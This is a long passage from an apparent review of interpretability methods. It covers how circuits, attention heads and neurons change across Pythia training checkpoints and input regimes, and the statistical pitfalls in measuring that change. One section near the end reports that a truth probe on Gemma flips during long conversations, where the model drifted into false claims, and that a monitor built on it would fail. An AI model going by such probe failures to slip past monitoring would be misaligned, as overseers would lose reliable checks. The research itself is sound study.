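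By step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear probe could decode almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints did no better. The information was present, but along a direction that none of these readouts used to choose the verb. Because the component appeared before the behaviour, neither the probe nor the model's answers can date both.

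To follow the readout across training, He and colleagues fitted the crosscoder described earlier to the readout's rows at 32 checkpoints, a method they call parameter-trajectory crosscoding. Fitting the crosscoder requires no text, and each of its features represents a group of tokens whose rows share a direction. The Pythia readouts reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600, about 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The choice of verb depended mostly on eight features when the final readout decoded hidden states from step 1,000. Removing them lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, while accuracy was 93% after removing matched random features instead.

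They also trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the readout developed earlier and the gap between the probe and the model's answers closed sooner, but the final losses were nearly equal. When a component seems to form can therefore depend on a training setting that barely affects the final loss.

The problem mainly affects early checkpoints, because once the readout has settled, each hidden state works best with the readout from its own checkpoint or a neighbouring one. Transplants into a single receiver also hold the readout fixed. The risk is greatest when researchers ablate a component separately at each checkpoint and compare the effects. They can check for the problem by scoring the hidden states from both checkpoints with both readouts.

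### Activations the receiver has never seen

A transplanted activation may be unlike any the receiver produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that swapping single coordinates makes this almost unavoidable. Suppose the activations for a class of inputs fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. They also tested three common methods, including alignment search, on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

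Swapping activations can produce a false match by activating a normally dormant pathway, a risk of patching mentioned earlier. Suppose natural activations are only ever $(1, 0)$ or $(0, 1)$, so a later neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1.5)$ is always silent. A swap that produces $(1, 1)$ gives this neuron an activation of 0.5. If the neuron happens to push the output in the expected direction, the swap appears to confirm the hypothesis. Real hybrids can also behave strangely. In another comparison in *Represented but misread*, the fine-tuned model's states lowered the base model's score to −0.48, far below the fine-tuned model's own −0.04.

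Grant and colleagues reply that unnatural activations are not always harmful. If later layers use only the sign of a value, changing it from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since it might leave the output unchanged but still alter a layer in between. They also propose adding a penalty to alignment search that keeps each swapped activation close to natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate.

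An activation copied from one checkpoint into another can be unusual for the receiving checkpoint because activation sizes changed during training. Researchers can rescale the copied activation, then check whether it is further from the receiving checkpoint's own activations than they are from each other. If it is, a failed swap is weak evidence that the component's function changed, because the swap may have failed only because the activation format changed.

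### Components that compensate

Because $M_0$ comes from an ablation, the score $R$ is also affected by the compensation described earlier, in which other components partly take over the work of an ablated one. Suppose the receiver scores 4 normally and 1 with the component ablated. If the receiver later develops a backup for the component, ablation lowers the score only to 3.5. A useless transplant then also scores 3.5, which is 88% of the normal score, although $R$ is 0. A nearly perfect transplant that scores 3.8 has an $R$ of 0.6, while the same score would have given 0.93 before the backup developed.

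One remedy is to hold all later components at their normal activations during the ablation and the swap, so that they cannot react. This measures only the component's direct effect and misses its effects through later layers. It also creates another combination of activations that the network would never produce.

The other remedy, mentioned earlier, is to remove the possible backups along with the component. Prakash and colleagues did something similar to find redundant heads in their first version of the box circuit, which had 90 heads. If $F$ is the accuracy of a set of heads and $K$ is a group of other heads they had already removed, the contribution of head $v$ is

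$$\frac{F(C\setminus K) - F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))}{F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))}.$$

Suppose a circuit is 66% accurate with either or both of two heads but 33% accurate with neither. Removing one head has no effect, so each seems useless. But when one head is in $K$, the other's contribution is $(0.66 - 0.33)/0.33$, or 100%. Prakash and colleagues dropped 18 of the 90 heads because they contributed less than 1% by this criterion. To compare a head's importance at two checkpoints, researchers would have to search for backups at both, because a head without a backup at the first may have one at the second.

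## Following a component's role in a circuit through training

A component's role depends on its connections to other components, so researchers tracking that role through training have to find the circuit around the component at every checkpoint. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) does this for Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of pretraining.

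Their main task was indirect object identification. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The metric is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".

### Finding the circuit at one checkpoint

Researchers treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads and whole layers of neurons, and its edges run from each node's output to the inputs of later nodes. Patching every edge separately would take too long for 154 checkpoints, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the sender's activation between the two sentences by the metric's gradient at the receiver's input. If the activation changes by 0.5 and the metric rises by 2 per unit, the estimated effect is 1. The gradient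 can vary between the two inputs, so EAP-IG, a refinement from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), averages it over several points between them.

Tigges and colleagues added the edges with the largest estimated effects first. They looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other edge carried its activation from the corrupted sentence. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give the usual formula for this faithfulness:

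$$\Phi = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M_{\text{model}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}.$$

If the model scores 3 on the clean sentence and −3 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 1.8 on the clean sentence has a faithfulness of $4.8/6$, or 80%.

### Scoring what a head does

A list of edges does not say what each head is for. Tigges and colleagues started from an algorithm that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 Small:

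1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that John's name has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads attend to Mary and copy the name to the output. In Pythia, copy suppression heads also help by lowering the score of the repeated name.

A name-mover head's copy score measures whether the head would write a given name if it attended only to that name. Researchers pass the name's early representation through the head's $W_O W_V$ matrix and then through the model's readout. The score is the share of names that appear among the five highest-scoring tokens in their own output. Successor heads, which turn "11" into "12" or "Thursday" into "Friday", have a similar score. Both scores depend on the readout, so a change in the readout can alter them even if the head stays the same.

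Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure the connections between heads. They ran the original sentence with one head's activation taken from the altered sentence and all other heads held at their original values, and recorded the values that a chosen group of receivers computed. They then reran the original sentence with the receivers set to those values. Any change in the output must have travelled from the head through the receivers.

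For each step of the algorithm, they divided the total absolute effect of the heads with the expected role by that of all heads that could affect the same receivers. This gives the share of the step that the known roles explain.

### The heads changed but the algorithm did not

In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4, written (4,6), became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, (5,9), lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, as (11,0) gained more of it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly level.

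The role-level measures also stayed roughly constant when individual heads changed function. Tigges and colleagues computed them for the indirect-object task in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints after the circuit had formed. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy suppression heads together.

An invented example shows how one dataset can support both conclusions. Suppose the heads have these absolute effects on the output at two checkpoints:

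| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Head X | 1.5, name-mover | 0.1, no longer a name-mover |
| Head Y | 0.3, name-mover | 1.7, name-mover |
| All other heads | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share due to name-movers | 1.8/2.4 = 75% | 1.7/2.4 = 71% |

Head X has lost its function, but the model still completes the task by copying a name. Someone who planned to disable the behaviour by ablating head X needs to know that the head has lost its function, while someone who wants to explain how the model picks the name needs to know that the model still copies it.

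The evidence for a stable algorithm is limited. The researchers classify heads afresh at each checkpoint, so their measures show only that some heads fill each role, and a share of 50% leaves half of a step unexplained. The test for the first step is also lenient, since a head needs only an above-average induction or duplicate-token score to pass. Tigges and colleagues tested stability only on the indirect-object task, whereas the successor heads belong to a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In that task, the successor role passed from head (5,9) to head (11,0), but nobody measured whether the rest of the algorithm persisted.

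Role labels may oversimplify what heads do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined head (2,6) of Pythia-160M, which Tigges and colleagues had called a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Haklay and colleagues also swapped the weights of pairs of heads, reasoning that heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They summarised the results with a silhouette score, which is near 1 if heads resemble their own group much more than any other and negative if they resemble another group more. The role groups from Tigges and colleagues scored 0.10 and random groups scored −0.24, so heads with the same label were more alike than randomly grouped heads but far from identical.

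### Turnover in other tasks and models

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found similar turnover in the heads used for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten seeds of Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B was 99% accurate by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that point, heads (15,7) and (15,2) carried the subject's number to the verb, but by step 18,000 head (13,7) had become the most important. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

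The neurons that process the subject's number changed much less. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by estimated effect and took the smallest top-ranked set that was at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for agreement. In Pythia-1B, this set had 21 neurons at step 18,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. Path patching showed that the important neurons mostly fed head (15,7) early on and head (13,7) later. Their role in the algorithm stayed the same, because they still supplied the subject's number to whichever head transported it. If we defined their role by the connection to (15,7), we would conclude that they had lost it.

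Induction can also move from some heads to others during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion active parameters, all of which developed induction early. In one of them, OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at first gave the relevant token 165 and 156 times as much attention as an even spread would. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1.

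Other induction heads kept their function. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that those in a 14-million-parameter model did so throughout training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, continued training a 124-million-parameter model on a different collection of English web text, and the same five heads passed the test for induction before and after. This was a mild challenge, because the two collections were similar and the extra training was short.

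Whether researchers see turnover also depends on how they follow the heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected a head at the end of training and traced it backwards. In a 160-million-parameter model, the head gave 0.9% of its attention to the relevant word at step 2,000, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end. This method shows when that head took up its final behaviour, but it would miss an earlier head that did the same job and then stopped, because that head would not be selected at the end. Choosing the best head again at each checkpoint would find the earlier head, but a graph of the best score alone wouldn't show that the head had changed.

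Trott studied previous-token heads by tracking the highest score among a model's heads at each checkpoint. A head's score was the attention it gave to the preceding token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first. The study covered nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and 16 checkpoints. At every size, the highest score rose sharply at around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier and reached higher values. The curves for pairs of seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99.

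The location of these heads was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Results across seeds were therefore similar on Trott's developmental axis but much less so on the positional one. Since each curve shows only the maximum over all heads, a smooth curve does not establish that the same head filled the role throughout training.

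Architecture may also affect how stable circuits are. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, in which groups of attention heads share the same keys and values (grouped-query attention). The Qwen circuits for indirect objects, induction and factual recall were more concentrated and more stable than Pythia's. However, the two families also differ in training data and other design choices, so this comparison alone can't show that grouped-query attention is the cause.

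### Overlap between circuits and its chance level

To put a number on turnover, researchers often use the Jaccard index, the number of components that two sets share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two unrelated sets of $a$ and $b$ components, drawn at random from $N$, share $ab/N$ components on average. Two random sets of 20 from 100 components share 4 on average, and their union then has 36, so the index is near 0.11. For two random sets of 60, the chance level is about 0.43. The same score can therefore be strong evidence that a small circuit persisted but no evidence that a large one did.

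A change in the set's size also lowers the index. In Pythia-1B, all 21 of the agreement neurons from step 18,000 were already in the 42-neuron set at step 8,000, but the index is only 0.5. The model has about 131,000 neurons of this kind, so random sets of these sizes would almost never share even one. The share of the smaller set that the larger one contains is more informative here.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B completes sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of". They traced which components contributed to each token at 40 checkpoints and in the final model, and sorted the 1,024 attention heads by role. General heads contribute across the whole sentence. Entity heads contribute mainly to the subject and the answer, relation-answer heads to the answers for one kind of relation, and answer-specific heads to the answer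 for a particular fact. Between the first checkpoint and the end of training, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, and the number of answer-specific heads rose from 11 to 99.

General heads overlapped strongly with those of the final model throughout training. Answer-specific heads had an overlap of only 0.2, even at the last checkpoint before the final one. More than two thirds of training lies between those two checkpoints, which come after 838 billion and 2,731 billion tokens. If both sets had 99 heads, an overlap of 0.2 would mean 33 shared heads, compared with about 10 by chance. Chance overlap is higher for the general heads because there are more of them. It is about 0.13 for two random sets of 233 heads, the number in the final model, and 0.05 for two random sets of 99.

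Some of the role changes may be small. A head counts as general if its average contribution (its general score) exceeds 0.1, and general heads can't also be answer-specific. An answer-specific head whose general score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 therefore leaves that group, although it may contribute to the answer exactly as before. Hakimi and colleagues also report that feed-forward layers were more stable than heads. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, so it can remain in use while the neurons responsible change.

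### How much turnover is noise

Circuit discovery can find different circuits in the same checkpoint. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They tested its stability by drawing 100 new samples from the same dataset, with replacement, and repeating the whole search on each one. They found that even the exact effect of an edge varies widely between prompts, and that gradient approximations and cutoffs add instability. Small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits.

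Wu and colleagues trace some of the noise to the way EAP-IG, the method that Tigges and colleagues used, averages gradients. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 during the first of two steps between the inputs and then stays there. The metric's gradient is 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. The true effect is 1, because the activation does not change while the gradient is 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 3. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by the change in activation during that step, which gives 1. Across new samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits their method found overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more.

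Changing the method also has a large effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with ACDC, which tests edges by patching them one at a time. For the same task and model, the edge overlap between the two methods' circuits was 0.60 in Pythia-70M, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.28 in Pythia-1.4B. Researchers who change methods between checkpoints could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

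As with dictionaries, repeating the method at one checkpoint gives the noise floor, here with two samples of prompts. If two searches at one checkpoint share 15 of 20 heads and searches at different checkpoints share 12, then noise accounts for 5 of the 8 apparent replacements. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits fluctuated less in larger models, and that the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed significantly even late in training. They did not subtract a noise floor, and they used only 70 prompts for the indirect-object task, so part of the fluctuation may be noise.

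This problem affects their evidence about individual heads less. The copy score of head (4,6) comes mainly from the model's weights, so a new sample of sentences would barely change it. The readout's main reorganisation was also over by 30 billion tokens. Yao and colleagues measured each head's effect by direct intervention and found lasting changes in eleven models. Noise alone therefore probably does not explain the turnover of heads, although it may explain much of the change in the exact list of edges.

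A threshold can make a small but real change look large. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in ten training runs of Pythia-160M. They replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different answer, and counted a set as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer on more than a set percentage of prompts, such as 90%. Between successive checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy, the size of the smallest set they found changed for at least one of three thresholds in 106 of 161 cases. With a 90% threshold, a drop in one head's success rate from 91% to 89% is enough to cause such a change.

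Some of the changes were much larger. In one run, accuracy on the indirect-object task stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Reporting success rates alongside the size of the set distinguishes these cases.

The number of prompts matters most near the threshold. He, Wu and colleagues tested claims that a smaller set would be enough in cases where the best candidate fell short of the threshold by at most two percentage points. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported them 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts still did so 15% of the time.

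### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with unlimited data, a search may not have a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so they could check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour and several interpretations of a single circuit. More than one algorithm also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces.

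This can create false turnover. Suppose either of two heads is enough to keep 80% of a model's performance, and the search selects whichever has the higher score. If the scores move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the search replaces one head with the other and the Jaccard index falls from 1 to 0, even though almost nothing in the model has changed. Researchers can check for this by testing the old circuit at the new checkpoint, as Prakash and colleagues did with their 72 heads. If the old circuit still meets the threshold, the new selection is not evidence that the old heads stopped working.

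Xu's experiments with six seeds of a small model show how a search can miss heads that matter. The model had to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, and the search selected a different set of heads for each seed. Xu concluded that the seeds use different circuits. But ablating the first seed's four heads in the second seed's model reduced accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as ablating the heads selected for that model. Ablating the second seed's heads in the first seed's model had no effect. The second model thus relied on the same four positions as the first, even though the search had not selected them.

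Equal accuracy does not show that two runs share a circuit either. He, Wu and colleagues studied ten runs that ended with between 91% and 99% accuracy on the indirect-object task. The answer depended on one head in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set they found had five heads. These counts alone do not show that the algorithms differ, because several heads can carry out one step together.

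Networks that add numbers on a clock face give a clearer case of different algorithms. In modular addition the sum wraps around, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied networks that place each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to its value. In the "clock" solution, the network multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

$$\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b).$$

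In the "pizza" solution, the network averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction $\phi = (\theta_a+\theta_b)/2$, at a distance of $|\cos((\theta_a-\theta_b)/2)|$ from the centre, up to a possible reversal of direction. The network then uses absolute values, which remove the effect of the reversal, to recover the doubled angle approximately:

$$|\cos\phi| - |\sin\phi| \approx \cos 2\phi = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b).$$

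For 2 + 3, the angles are 60° and 90°. The clock adds them to get 150°, the angle for 5. The pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, which is at 75° and almost at the edge of the circle, and doubling that angle gives the same answer. For 1 + 7, the points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The clock still works, but a pizza network has to rely on other circles, where the numbers are spaced differently and 1 and 7 are not opposite.

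Both kinds of network can answer every question correctly, and both arrange numbers in circles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that small changes to the design or the initial weights could determine which solution a network learned, and that some networks used both at once. If training shifted such a network from one solution to the other, its accuracy and circular arrangement could stay the same. To detect the shift, researchers would have to compare pairs of numbers with the same sum but different distances between them. On any one circle, the clock's signal for the correct answer is equally strong for all such pairs, while the pizza's weakens as the two points approach opposite sides.

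## Checking whether a component does the same job on different inputs

Researchers can distinguish a clock network from a pizza network by comparing how the network handles different kinds of input. They can use the same approach within a single checkpoint to test whether a component does the same job in two input regimes. With only one checkpoint, they don't need to match the component across checkpoints first.

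### Measuring the job in each regime

As when comparing layers, researchers should choose the regimes and their inputs before they look at any results. They then measure three things in each regime:

- **Response:** which inputs activate the component. The regimes share no inputs, so researchers can correlate activations only if the inputs come in pairs, such as "44 + 22 =" and "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". Without pairs, they can compare how the activation depends on a labelled property, such as whether the subject is plural.
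- **Direction:** whether a direction fitted in one regime works in the other. This doesn't apply to single neurons, whose weights fix their directions.
- **Effect:** how ablation changes the output, with the same replacement value in both regimes.

The noise floor comes from comparing two random halves of one regime. The comparison between regimes should also use halves, because smaller samples are noisier.

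Suppose a unit has activation $a$, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - c)$, where $c$ comes from another unit. With four inputs per regime, the results might be:

| | English text | Computer code |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $a$ | 1, 3, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 2 |
| Average activation | 2 | 2 |
| Value of $c$ | 0 | 4 |
| Later neuron | 1, 3, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Later neuron with $a$ ablated | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
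| Average effect of ablation | 2 | 0 |

The unit is equally active on English and code, but ablating it matters only on English. If the English inputs are split in half, the average effect of ablation differs between the halves by at most 1, while any English half differs from any code half by at least 1.5. The difference between English and code is therefore larger than the noise, although a real experiment would need many more inputs.

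### Neurons that seem to change meaning

A common way to interpret a neuron is to read the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the result depends on the dataset. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the Quora sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia set, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card from a pocket.

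Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. However, patterns were just as common for random directions as for neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each collection occupies its own part of the activation space, where similar sentences lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble each other.

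Some relations between neurons and tokens held across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five levels of a neuron's activation and counted how often common tokens appeared at each level. Within a single dataset, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the levels for 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but that is far more than chance would produce, since five levels in random order would show it only 1.7% of the time in even one dataset.

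Neuron 221 kept the same function across datasets because its weights were fixed, but the short descriptions of it were wrong. Combining the datasets would have exposed some of these errors. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences did not overlap, so none of one dataset's top sentences would have made a combined top ten.

### Circuits that tasks share

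*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Medium with a task that lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Path patching identified 29 important heads for the first task and 28 for the second, and 25 heads were in both sets. Less similar tasks shared far fewer components. For example, the task of completing a later year shared only 4 of its 18 components with the colour task.

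Three inhibition heads were important only in the indirect-object task, where they steer later heads away from the repeated name. Disrupting them in the colour task slightly improved the results, so someone relying on ablation might conclude that they had a different function there, or none. But they were active in that task, and spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced them to attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a separate head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

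The gain in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the intervention used the correct answer. The later heads provide more informative evidence, because they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed roughly three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The inhibition heads could apparently do the same job in both tasks but received a poor signal in one.

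Comparing only the most important heads can also miss a shared function. In GPT2-XL, the top ten heads for the two tasks did not overlap, yet at least five of the indirect-object heads performed the same operation on both tasks.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, extracted circuits for ten tasks in five larger models. The circuits for calculating an expression were similar whether it was written in digits or words, but the circuit for spelling out the same expression was different. They also tested whether each circuit could perform the other tasks, because a few shared edges can produce most of an effect even when the overlap is low. This test can mislead if a circuit contains more edges than its task needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a spelling circuit with 2.5% of the model's edges could also calculate reasonably well, which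 Kisako and colleagues attribute to surplus edges.

Two studies of arithmetic seem to disagree about how much different formats share. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found the most important 1% of neurons for sums in digits and for the same sums in words, in 13 models:

| Format | Median accuracy | Jaccard overlap with the neurons for digits |
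|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. When a problem in words barely engaged the neurons for digits, the model nearly always got it wrong. Some of the low overlap may be noise, since a model's important neurons may be harder to estimate in a format it handles badly. Comparing the important neurons from random halves of the Italian problems would show how high the overlap could be given that noise.

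In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found more sharing in Llama-3-8B between arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. They identified neurons that mattered in all three formats, then took problems the model solved in one format but not in another. Copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of separate circuits.

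However, a probe could already decode the answer in many of the layers involved, so the transplant may have copied over an answer the model had already computed. If so, the result would show that the rest of the model uses these neurons' outputs in the same way in each format, but not that the neurons compute the answer in the same way. Naganna and colleagues also labelled each shared neuron by the arithmetic patterns it responds to, such as results within a certain range. On average, only 30.6% had exactly the same labels in all three formats, although the labels usually overlapped.

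The two studies are compatible. Naganna and colleagues identified the shared neurons using only problems that the model solved, and De Varda and colleagues found that solved problems engaged the neurons for digits more strongly.

Both studies searched for important neurons separately in each format. Choosing components in one regime and keeping them fixed in the others is a stricter test, which Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied to Pythia-410M. Their prompts contained 50 or 150 copies of one symbol among 200, in four different orderings. They measured how much the count changed the model's preference between two answer words. If the change is $\Delta$ and patching a set of heads produces a change of $\Gamma$, the set scores

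$$1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

With $\Delta = 2$, a set that produces 1.6 scores 0.8, and one that overshoots to 5 scores −0.5.

When Li and colleagues chose eight heads for one ordering and tested them on another, the scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. Ablating sets chosen separately for each ordering removed 66% to 92% of the effect, but choosing new heads each time, like refitting a direction, shows only that some heads matter for that ordering. Some sets did transfer widely. Ablating eight heads chosen on prompts made of symbols lowered the model's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points when it judged which of two statements was supported by more written reports, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

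### A formal definition of circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines stability across subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits. For a subtask $s$, the importance of an edge $e$ is the average change in a performance measure $L$ when researchers ablate it:

$$c_s(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim s}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

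where $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without the edge. Sun calls the full list of importances a soft circuit, because it gives every edge a degree of importance instead of including or excluding it. The similarity $K$ of two soft circuits is the rank correlation of their importances. Two subtasks are $\alpha$-equivalent if $K \ge \alpha$. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

$$\inf_{S\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s'\sim S}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon,$$

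meaning that the average similarity of two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every division $S$ of the task that researchers consider.

If three edges have importances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in one subtask and 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 in another, $K$ is 1 because their order is the same. The average also depends on the number of subtasks, because the same subtask can be drawn twice. With uncorrelated circuits, the average would be 0.5 for two equally common subtasks and 0.1 for ten. Averages are therefore comparable only between divisions with similar numbers of subtasks.

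Sun's first case study divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. In Gemma-2-2B, the subtasks formed roughly five families at a threshold of $\alpha = 0.6$. Problems with the longer number first were in a different family from those with the longer number second, and swapping the operands' lengths sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. At $\alpha = 0.4$, all 64 subtasks formed one family, so whether the model has "one addition circuit" depends on the threshold.

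The second study tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions. Adding parentheses to an expression that contains only "not" doesn't change the answer, but phi-1.5 used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when Sun added them. When expressions contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The circuits again differed, but performance was stable, and Sun considers the difference in circuits appropriate. This is debatable, because a model with one general method for evaluating expressions could use the same circuit with and without parentheses.

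In the third study, two larger models judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Prompting them to reason step by step made their circuits more stable across five parts of the dataset. But Sun had divided the dataset at random, so the differences between the parts measure how much the circuit estimates vary by chance. The result shows that the estimates became more consistent, but it does not show whether the models treated different kinds of statement more alike.

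### Representations that change during a conversation

Input regimes can also change within a single text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?". A question's margin is the classifier's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one, so a negative margin means the classifier scores the false answer higher.

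Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and adding two examples made the margins negative. The classifier might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to its training data. They then replayed longer conversations, including one in which the model claimed to be conscious and one in which it praised the spiritual power of chakras. The margins became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed positive for general science questions. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to zero.

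An unsupervised method for finding such directions was less robust. Lampinen and colleagues kept only the 70 of 100 runs in which the method was at least 90% accurate on general questions without a conversation. After a conversation, the directions from these runs often did worse than chance even on general questions. When used for steering, a direction that pushed the model towards "yes" in an empty context pushed it towards "no" after the chakra conversation, but not after the one about consciousness.

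The classifier's direction may have represented different things on different inputs, or it may have tracked one thing throughout, such as which answer fits the role the model is playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margins switched back and forth with the speaker, which fits the second explanation. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. If the role explanation is right, the direction tracked the same thing throughout and the label "factuality" was wrong. A monitor that relied on that label would fail under either explanation. The study covered few conversations. Its main measurements came after the answer, so they can't show whether the direction influenced what the model said.

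### Two opposite errors

A narrow dataset can make a component with many purposes look as if it has only one. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures the presence of song titles and $x_2$ the presence of dates. In a dataset without dates, the neuron looks exactly like a song detector, and more text of the same kind would not reveal the error. Researchers need inputs in which song titles and dates vary independently.

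The opposite error is to conclude that a component does two jobs when it does one. If a component has an effect $e$ on inputs that require its function and no effect on others, its average effect is $p\,e$, where $p$ is the share of inputs that require the function. Suppose a head has an effect of 2 when a text repeats a name and no effect otherwise, and names repeat in 90% of stories but only 10% of legal documents. Its average effect is 1.8 in stories and 0.2 in legal documents, although it does the same job in both. Comparing random halves would not reveal this error, because the difference in averages is real and would recur in every sample.

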